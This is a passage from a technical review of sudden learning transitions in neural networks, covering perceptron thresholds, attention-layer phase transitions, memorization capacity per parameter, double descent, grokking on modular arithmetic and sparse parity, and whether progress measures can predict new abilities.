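The calculation averages the number of wrong students that survive over all possible training sets, and rare training sets can dominate that average. Suppose that one training set in a million leaves a billion wrong students and the others leave none. The average is 1,000, but with a typical training set only the teacher survives. If the average goes to zero, the chance of any wrong student surviving must also go to zero. The calculation therefore proves that learning is perfect above the threshold, but not that it is imperfect below it.

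This averaging is known as the annealed approximation. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated it as one of two useful simplifications of the exact theory. The exact theory uses the replica method, which averages the logarithm of the number of survivors and so describes a typical training set. In 1990 the physicist Györgyi calculated with this method that the jump occurs at about 1.245 examples per weight. Haussler and colleagues noted that computer searches through every possible student, for N up to 32, were consistent with this value. Barbier and colleagues obtained 1.249 from the formula they proved in 2017.

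Mathematicians had first proved upper bounds on the threshold. In 1991 Baum and Lyuu proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that 2.0821 examples per weight are enough. Lyuu and Rivin then showed in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the average count changes from exponential growth to decay at 1.44797 examples per weight. No method could bring the threshold below 1, because each label carries at most one bit and N binary weights contain N bits.

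### What an algorithm can find

Above 1.249 examples per weight, the teacher is almost certainly the only student that fits the data, but finding it could mean searching through 2^N candidates. Barbier and colleagues calculated that a fast algorithm, generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), finds the teacher only above about 1.493. GAMP repeatedly updates an estimate of every weight and its uncertainty. They call the interval between 1.249 and 1.493 a hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there and suspected that none exists. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that can find a student that fits the data, at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight.

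Someone using GAMP would therefore still see a jump, but only with more examples than the best possible learner needs. With N = 1,000, the best possible learner needs about 1,250 examples and GAMP needs about 1,490. For a continuous-weight perceptron in which some weights are zero, the same paper found no transition and no hard phase. GAMP was optimal at every P/N, and ordinary logistic regression did almost as well.

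The error falls with even less warning in a variant with binary weights called the symmetric door. This network outputs +1 if the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction and −1 if it is close to zero. When the two outputs are equally common, the best possible error stays at chance until P/N reaches 1, then drops straight to zero. GAMP reaches zero error at P/N = 1.566. Barbier and colleagues trained a standard network with two hidden layers on the same task, and it learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more data.

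### Hidden units that specialize

Binary weights are unusual in practice, but networks with continuous weights can also produce a jump if they have hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) studied a network of K perceptrons that vote on the answer, with a teacher of the same form.

With little data, the best estimate of the teacher's weights is the same for every hidden unit, because the examples show roughly what the network does as a whole but not what each unit contributes. Above a critical amount of data, the units specialize, and each becomes strongly correlated with a different unit in the teacher. With two hidden units and continuous weights, specialization begins at 2.04 examples per input, or about one per weight. The overlaps separate continuously from that point, which physicists call a second-order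 transition.

With a very large number of hidden units, specialization becomes a first-order transition, in which the order parameter itself jumps. The best possible error levels off at about 28 percent and shows no sign of the coming drop until there are 7.65 examples per weight. It then drops discontinuously and keeps falling in inverse proportion to the amount of data. A specialized solution exists from 7.17 examples per weight onward, but it doesn't account for the examples best until 7.65.

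The gap between the best learner and a practical algorithm is also much larger here than in the binary perceptron. Aubin and colleagues found that message passing stays on the plateau unless the number of examples per weight grows at least in proportion to K. Making the committee larger can therefore greatly delay the improvement, even when a learner with unlimited computing time would have enough data. A network with linear hidden units has no such transition, because its units are equivalent to one combined unit.

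The committee machine has far more inputs than hidden units. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, trained on a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. They point out that large language models scale similarly, since compute-optimal training increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

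In a network with one hidden layer, they found that the student first learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, without separating its individual features. Once there is enough data, the hidden units begin to specialize. If the teacher's hidden units differ in how strongly they affect its output, the student learns their features one after another, strongest first, but if the strengths are all equal, the whole layer specializes together. The structure of the task thus determines whether an observer sees many small transitions or a single large one. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input specialize first, and deeper teachers are harder to learn.

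In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen (2026) connected this sequence to scaling laws. In a network with a hierarchy of features, each feature's overlap jumps discontinuously when the feature becomes learnable, while the total error follows a scaling law. This is a solvable example of how a smooth loss can be the sum of many abrupt gains. The derivation is heuristic, but Nguyen checked it numerically. A smaller student trained with Adam, a gradient method widely used for language models, came close to the theoretical optimum.

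### Attention layers

Language models rely on attention, which lets the network combine information from different tokens. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analysed a single attention layer that could solve a task by weighting tokens either by their position in the sentence or by their content. The teacher used a mixture of the two, and the researchers varied the number of training sentences relative to d, the length of the list of numbers representing each token.

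They tracked two order parameters, the overlap of the learned weights with the teacher's content-based weights and with the code for token position. Below a critical amount of data, the solution with the lowest training loss had zero overlap with the content-based weights. Above that threshold, its overlap with those weights was well above zero and its overlap with position was zero. The error on new sentences also dropped noticeably at the switch. The more the teacher relied on position, the more data the switch required. In their main example, the attention layer did worse below the threshold than a simple linear layer that can use only positions. In every setting they tried, it overtook the linear layer only at or above the threshold.

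Both solutions exist on either side of the threshold. The difference between their training losses changes gradually and reverses sign when the switch occurs, so a researcher could in principle predict the switch by tracking that difference. But Cui and colleagues reached the content-based solution by starting the student at the teacher's own weights, which nobody has for a real task. When they started from random weights, training sometimes reached one solution, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

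Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the copying step of an induction head, the mechanism by which language models continue repeated sequences. They compared two kinds of attention on the same task. In softmax attention, the standard kind, the weights given to different tokens are positive and add up to one. With it, the copying pattern appeared through a first-order transition as the amount of data grew. With linear attention, a simplified version, a second-order transition came first and the pattern then developed smoothly, as a crossover. The type of attention therefore determined whether the ability arrived abruptly. The softmax network also showed the transition when trained with Adam, which makes this one of the more convincing cases for practical networks.

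### How far the analogy reaches

Random inputs make the calculations possible, but text is highly structured. The sentences in Cui and colleagues' model consist of independent random tokens, and their experiments used only two tokens per sentence. Barbier and colleagues extended their 2025 theory to correlated inputs and tested it on images of handwritten digits, where it captured the model's performance. But another network generated the correct answers, so the student could in principle represent the rule exactly, which isn't guaranteed for most of what a language model has to learn. Noise is less of a problem. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* found that sudden transitions persist when some of the labels are wrong, although the amount of data at which they occur changes.

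The assumption of infinite size matters little in some of the simulations. Cui and colleagues found that simulations at d = 1,000 agreed well with the theory, and that the agreement improved with size. But they note that there is no tractable way to define an infinite-size limit for real models. A language model has billions of parameters, but a particular skill may depend on only a small number of them, and a transition in that part of the network could be quite gradual.

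A bigger difficulty is that most of these calculations don't describe the path that gradient descent takes. They describe the students that best account for a given amount of data, as if training had run for as long as necessary. Barbier and colleagues explicitly make no theoretical claims about the path. In language-model pretraining, more steps usually also mean more data, but a network can take a long time to learn what its data already allow. In grokking, for example, accuracy on unseen examples rises long after the network has memorized the training set. Barbier and colleagues estimate that for many teachers the time needed to specialize grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In their tests, learning was hardest when the teacher's output weights took only a few discrete values, and the training algorithms got trapped in unspecialized solutions.

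For safety, it matters whether a network lacks an ability because it has too little data or because the training algorithm hasn't found it. If the data falls below the theory's threshold for determining a rule, no training method can recover the rule. Above the threshold, a better algorithm could produce the missing ability without new data or parameters. A tester who sees the error plateau can't tell from the error alone which is the case.

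The models are also a weaker guide to the effects of capacity than the measure "examples per weight" might suggest. In the binary perceptron, N is the size of both the student and the teacher, so raising N makes both the network larger and the rule harder. A developer who trains a larger language model changes the student but not the task. When only the student grows, the error can behave quite differently. In double descent, for example, it peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again. A threshold of 1.25 examples per weight therefore doesn't translate into a critical parameter count for a language model.

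## Training data that exceeds a model's memory

The amount of training data a language model can store does depend mainly on its parameter count. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) put this limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also suggested that a model begins to generalize when its training data no longer fits. If that were right, researchers could calculate from a network's size how much data would push it from memorizing to learning rules. Later work broadly supports the 3.6-bit measurement but not the proposed explanation of when generalization begins.

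### Memory measured in bits

A language model can be used to compress text. If it gives a text probability p, the text takes −log2 p bits to encode, so better predictions mean fewer bits. Part of this reduction comes from general patterns in the language, which Morris and colleagues count as generalization. They estimate that part with a reference model and call the rest unintended memorization, meaning information about the particular training set. If a sentence takes 120 bits to encode with the reference model and 90 with the trained model, the unintended memorization is 30 bits.

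With real text, the result depends on how good the reference model is. The team therefore began with random strings, because learning one doesn't help a model predict another. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorized some of that string.

They trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of bits a model stored grew with the set at first and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity rose by 3.64 bits for each added parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 500,000 parameters holds 1.8 million bits, or about 2,560 strings. If it trains on 5,120 strings, it can store only about half of their content. Doubling numerical precision from 16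 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The team then trained models on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Unintended memorization again grew until it reached the models' capacity, then fell with more data as the models began to generalize.

### Between one bit and four

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test by training all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model. They measured 3.95 bits per parameter after 256,000 training steps but only 3.04 after 16,000, so a short experiment underestimates capacity. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. These stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their size and which layers they modified.

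Estimates based on facts are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), they also found that rounding the weights to 8 bits barely affects capacity, while rounding to 4 bits cuts it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, capacity depends much more on total parameters than on active ones. With 32 experts, it fell by a factor of just 1.3, although only 8.8 percent of the parameters were active at a time.

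Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity is proportional to parameter count. For random sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the linear scaling in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning. But their calculation excludes the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token and held 99 percent of the parameters in the largest experiment. When they counted all parameters, the six largest sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. Training the table also helps models memorize facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), models with trainable embeddings could memorize 16 relations at a width of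 128, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. It seems fairer to include the table, and the result then supports Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter.

The lowest figure comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), in which Song and Ye adapted the method to small transformers that had to memorize one random label per input.

| Study | Stored material | Bits per parameter |
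|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1–2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

So 3.6 is a reasonable figure for well-trained GPT-style models on random text, but it isn't universal. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4.

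### Double descent

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, error on unseen data peaked around the point where the training set began to exceed the model's capacity. This is an example of double descent, in which a network's error on unseen data first falls as it gets more parameters, then rises to a peak where the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. The same peak can appear when the training set grows and the network stays fixed, so that adding data temporarily makes predictions worse.

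Linear regression shows why. Suppose that y = wx + noise, and that we estimate w from a single example as y/x. The estimate is off by noise/x, so if x is 0.01, noise of size 1 puts it off by 100. A second example helps, because the noise is then divided by √(x₁² + x₂²), which is rarely so small. Surprisingly, a second parameter helps too. Infinitely many pairs of weights then fit the single example exactly, and the usual method picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The noise is again divided by √(x₁² + x₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are now the two inputs of that one example.

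With many examples and parameters, the singular values of the data matrix take the place of x. They measure how much the examples vary in each direction, and *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) derives the central role of the smallest one. For n examples, d parameters, independent normally distributed inputs and noise of variance 1, the average squared error due to noise is

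d/(n − d − 1) if d < n − 1, and n/(d − n − 1) if d > n + 1

| Parameters, with 100 examples | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The average is infinite between 99 and 101 parameters. Swapping n and d leaves the numbers unchanged, so the table also describes a model with 100 parameters and a growing training set. The table omits another error, which arises because 100 examples can't fully determine a signal spread over 1,000 weights, so adding parameters doesn't always improve predictions overall.

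Physicists and statisticians knew of such peaks long before the phenomenon had a name. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) cites a 1989 paper as possibly the first demonstration in linear regression. Belkin and colleagues made the peaks widely known in 2019 by showing them in small neural networks, random-feature models and decision trees. Later that year, Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated them in modern deep networks, as a function of model size, training time and dataset size. They also replaced parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. By this definition, a network can pass through the peak by training longer, even if its parameter count stays the same.

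### Regularization turns the peak into a crossover

A common form of regularization adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, where λ is a constant. In linear regression, this penalty changes the factor that multiplies noise in a direction with singular value s from 1/s to s/(s² + λ). With λ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the factor drops from 100 to 0.1. With s = 1, it drops only from 1 to 0.91, so the penalty suppresses directions in which the data vary little and barely affects the others. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that a well-chosen penalty removes the peak in certain linear regressions, and reports that it reduces the peak in neural networks.

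Stopping training early has a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the peak was most prominent when some labels were wrong and less prominent with early stopping, as *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) suggest that such standard precautions may be why double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

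Regularization also determines whether the change is a phase transition. If n and d grow to infinity in a fixed ratio, the error without regularization diverges at d/n = 1, which is a true critical point. With any fixed penalty, scaled to the size of the data, the curve stays smooth even in that limit, so the change is a crossover. The error doesn't jump from one level to another in either case.

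Measurements of memory also look gradual. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 550,000 parameters on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The adapter stored 98 percent of the content of 800 random strings, 93 percent of 1,600 and 54 percent of 3,200. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) studies diffusion models of text, which generate data by removing noise step by step. As the training set grew, perplexity rose and then fell. Over the same range, the models became worse at restoring corrupted training examples and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates met.

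### Does a full memory force generalization?

Morris and colleagues offered one theory, which is that a model that can't store its examples separately has to use what they have in common, and this leads it to generalize. They originally wrote that "grokking" begins when capacity fills up, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word. *Too Big to Think* (2025) supports the theory with experiments on arithmetic. Small models that couldn't memorize the training examples learned rules that worked on new problems, while larger models relied on memorized answers.

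Part of the theory follows from the definition of capacity. Once a model's memory is full, it can lower its training loss further only by using patterns that several examples share. But a full memory isn't sufficient for generalization, because models trained on the random strings filled their memory and had no shared patterns to learn. Nor is it necessary. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all the possible problems. For the prime 113, the answers carry about 43,000 bits, so at 0.785 bits per parameter a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize them. If generalization required a full memory, networks above the corresponding size for their prime should have memorized first, but many generalized immediately.

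Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorization and generalization. Larger networks do both faster, but the time needed to memorize falls more steeply with size. Small networks therefore generalize first, while larger ones memorize first and generalize much later, a pattern called grokking. Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed was strongly correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent, but was about 48 percent larger.

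*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) follows individual training runs on an artificial language. The grammar allowed 100,000 five-word combinations, and the models trained on half of them. At first, the probabilities of trained and held-out combinations rose together, almost to the level expected from perfect knowledge of the grammar. Later, the larger models raised the probabilities of the combinations they had seen and lowered those of the others. Recording which half was in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. The largest model, with roughly 200,000 parameters, learned the grammar first even though it could hold about 700,000 bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured.

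These results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues compared trained models across dataset sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same run. A model could learn the general rules first, then spend the rest of a long run memorizing as much of the data as it has capacity for. By the end, a model with a small training set would appear to have mostly memorized and one with a large training set to have mostly generalized, even though both began by generalizing.

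With enough data, image generators and other diffusion models learn to produce valid new outputs before they memorize their training examples. In an experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a model trained on 256 examples produced valid outputs only by copying, but one trained on 16,384 produced valid new ones before it began to memorize. The time until memorization grew in proportion to the number of examples. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that in most practical setups this time exceeds any reasonable training budget. A model may therefore never memorize its data, even if it has the capacity to do so.

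The training method also affects how much a model memorizes. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition in two ways, by imitating example answers and by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the version trained by imitation had stored about three times as much information about the particular examples.

### Frontier models are past the threshold

The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much real text it takes to exceed a model's memory. Its constant E, the unpredictability that remains for an ideal predictor, is 1.69 in natural logarithms, or about 2.4 bits per token. If a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, its training text exceeds that capacity above about 1.5 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, more than 13 times the threshold. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion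 parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That model can store about 29 billion bits, less than a thousandth of the unpredictable content of its training text.

By the same estimate, however, Gopher had room for all of its training text. Its 280 billion parameters could hold about 1 trillion bits, and its 300 billion training tokens contained about 0.7 trillion. The comparison is close, because at 2 bits per parameter the text would have been slightly too large. But Gopher clearly generalized, and it was trained on most of its text only about once, far fewer times than the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed to store facts at full density. A full memory is therefore unlikely to have been what made Gopher generalize.

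Developers now train well beyond the threshold, so crossing it can't explain new abilities in frontier models. More parameters still let a model retain more rare facts, but the capacity measurements give no reason to expect a jump at a particular size. Fine-tuning is different because the datasets can be small enough for a model to memorize. When Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in an adapter's training examples, the adapter stored 92 percent of the secret bits under imitation training and none under GRPO. A sudden rise in a test score may therefore reflect only memorized answers if test questions leaked into the fine-tuning set.

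## Modular addition and sparse parity: late and sudden generalization

A network that has memorized its training answers may still learn the rule behind them if training continues. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described small networks whose accuracy on unseen problems stayed near chance long after they had fitted the training set, then rose to almost 100 percent. The delay and the suddenness have partly different causes. The delay depends on the amount of training data and the network's initial weights, while sudden improvement can occur even in networks that never memorize.

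### Division modulo 97

The best-known example is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Power and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of all possible problems and tested it on the other half. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network couldn't use its digits or size. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols.

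The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen problems barely moved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to get close to perfect. Anyone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize. The loss on unseen problems didn't predict the later improvement either, since it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000.

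The delay before generalization grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the problems in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With large training sets, accuracy on training and unseen problems rose almost together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the training budget, even when trained on 95 percent of the problems.

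### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network does arithmetic. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

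For a frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching identity for sine. Each possible answer c gets a score that is approximately a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every one of these cosines equals 1 when c is the correct answer.

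With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The main network used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, but at k = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4. To check their account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent.

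### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the trained network's method, they could look for early signs of it in previous checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the ability becomes visible. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training problems when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network starts to depend on rotation.

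| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training set) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces its memorized solution with one based on rotation, but the training loss and the loss on unseen problems both stay flat. The loss on unseen problems drops suddenly only in the final cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

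The loss on unseen problems is continuous and also drops suddenly, so this jump isn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Seeing the gradual change requires a continuous measure of the right mechanism. Sudden improvement doesn't require memorization either. With enough data, the gap between the training loss and the loss on unseen problems disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply some way into training.

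### Sparse parity

Sparse parity isolates abrupt generalization in a simple task. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The learner does not know which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits. A random example rules out each wrong set with probability 1/2, so after 24 examples there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that any wrong set still fits. A small number of examples is therefore almost always enough to determine the right set, but the learner still has to find it.

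Finding some of the bits doesn't help a learner find the rest. Suppose it has found two of the three bits. The third is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it reverses the answer, so the learner is still right only half the time, no better than if it knew none of them. Accuracy in sparse parity gives no feedback until the learner has all k bits, whereas in a task with ten separate steps, improving one step raises the chance of completing the whole task.

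In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on strings of up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. They used new random examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. In almost all the configurations, error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

In a million training runs, none succeeded very early. If training found the solution by random search, some would have. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on the random choice of training examples.

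### What grows during the plateau

Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, can be larger for the relevant bits from the start. For a single unit with 51 inputs of +1 or −1, all weights equal to 1, and four relevant bits, their formula gives an average gradient of about 0.0011 in size for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each of the others. The gradient on any one example is +1, −1 or 0, so the difference can be distinguished from noise only after several hundred thousand examples. Ordinary training accumulates this weak signal in the weights step by step.

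The growth can also accelerate. In a simplified network that multiplies k sums of inputs, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. With k = 3 and equal weights w, this means

dw/dt = w²

The weight w starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.02 at time 50, 0.1 at time 90 and 1 at time 99. Barak and colleagues proved that when k is at least 3, as n grows, this network spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent.

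In ordinary networks, they measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained on random labels. Not every network plateaus on this task. In wide two-layer networks with a polynomial activation function, the error fell steadily from the beginning. When the team used a small fixed training set instead of fresh examples, the networks memorized first and generalized later, as in grokking.

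### Weight decay and the cheaper circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why a network would abandon a memorized solution that already fits its training data. They compare two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that applies a general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Raising confidence lowers the training loss, but weight decay penalizes larger weights more. If the rule circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and then gradually shifts to the rule.

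Using the rule requires the same resources however many training problems there are, whereas memorizing requires more with each new problem. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient and above which the rule is. A network that groks fits its whole training set before it generalizes, so it has room for the answers, and the critical size is not the point at which it runs out of memory.

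The theory led to two new predictions that succeeded, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to known curves. One was that a network could lose the rule after learning it, which Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the removed problems fell from near perfect to near zero, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The other prediction was that the two circuits might coexist near the critical size. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with partial accuracy, in one case 83 percent.

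The theory's main weakness is that grokking also happens without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step example. Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete for this reason and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect. They also leave open why the general circuit takes longer to form.

### From fixed to learned features

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay in generalization without relying on weight decay. In the "lazy" regime, a network keeps its random initial features and changes only how it combines them, while in the "rich" regime it also changes the features. Grokking occurs if the network first fits the training set with its initial features and only later learns better ones.

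The amount of data determines whether late generalization can happen. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. If D is 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. With an amount of data between these two, the network can fit its training data early but generalizes only after its features change.

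Kumar and colleagues produced grokking in a two-layer network with no weight decay, even as the weights grew overall, so shrinking weights cannot be the cause in every case. They also controlled the delay before generalization with a single number that scales the network's output. Raising it lengthened the delay, and lowering it far enough removed grokking altogether, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) accordingly describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization.

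The two explanations can be combined. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weight decay triggers or speeds up the move from lazy to rich training. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear. Feature learning can't explain every case of grokking, because *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden features to change.

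### A phase transition, but in what?

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a first-order transition, in which an order parameter jumps. They analysed networks after training had settled, and varied the noise, the amount of data or the width. At the transition, some hidden units align with the rule while others do not, much as droplets and vapour coexist when water condenses. In experiments on a cubic function, the transition became sharper as the researchers scaled up the network and the data together, as a true phase transition should.

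This is good evidence that features can appear abruptly as conditions change. It is weaker evidence about the delay within a single run, because the horizontal axis isn't training time. The main approximation also removes the gap between training and unseen examples, and the calculation for modular addition uses every possible pair, which leaves no unseen problems. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reports that some researchers instead compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. The paper proposes to settle the question by repeating the experiment at several sizes, tracking an internal quantity and testing whether a smooth crossover fits. A separate test would be needed to determine whether the transition is first-order.

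Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives three stages of learning from the training equations of a two-layer network. In the first, the output layer fits the training answers using random hidden features. Weight decay then helps make the signal sent back to the hidden layer informative about the answers. In the second stage, each hidden unit independently climbs towards a peak of a data-dependent "energy" function. For addition modulo an odd number, Tian proves that with a squared activation every peak is a single frequency, the same kind of feature Nanda and colleagues found. In the third stage, units with similar features push each other apart, and training concentrates on the frequencies that are still missing.

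The theory also predicts how much data a network needs to learn the rule. Addition modulo M has M² possible pairs, but on the order of M log M random pairs are enough to preserve the generalizing peaks. The required fraction of pairs therefore falls almost sevenfold when M goes from 100 to 1,000. Tian's experiments matched the predicted trend, with a sharp boundary between memorizing and generalizing. The training data must also be diverse, because only memorizing peaks remain if all the problems have the same answer.

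Near the boundary, both kinds of peak can exist, and the training settings determine which kind a network reaches. With M = 127 and 20 percent of the pairs used for training, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 found the general solution, while one trained at 0.005 memorized the training pairs.

### Progress measures for an unknown ability

The measures that worked best for modular addition, restricted and excluded loss, required the finished network because they depend on the five frequencies that one run ended up using. Most progress measures are likewise derived from a completed mechanism, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

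Tian's theory could help with part of the problem because it predicts the type of feature the network will learn. A researcher could watch for the weights to concentrate on a few frequencies without knowing in advance which ones. Nanda and colleagues tracked such a measure, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, so it would have given much less warning than restricted loss.

More general measures don't show what the network is learning. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' network, but in Kumar and colleagues' examples the weights grew before generalization. Measuring weight movement, as Barak and colleagues did, requires no knowledge of the hidden bits. It could show that a network is learning something during a plateau, but not which ability will appear.

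A more promising approach is to take a measure developed on one finished model and apply it to the next. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same rotation method in networks with different depths, prime numbers and fractions of the data used for training. It is much harder to tell whether the mechanisms behind an ability such as finding software flaws recur as reliably in successive language models.

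### Grokking in language-model pretraining

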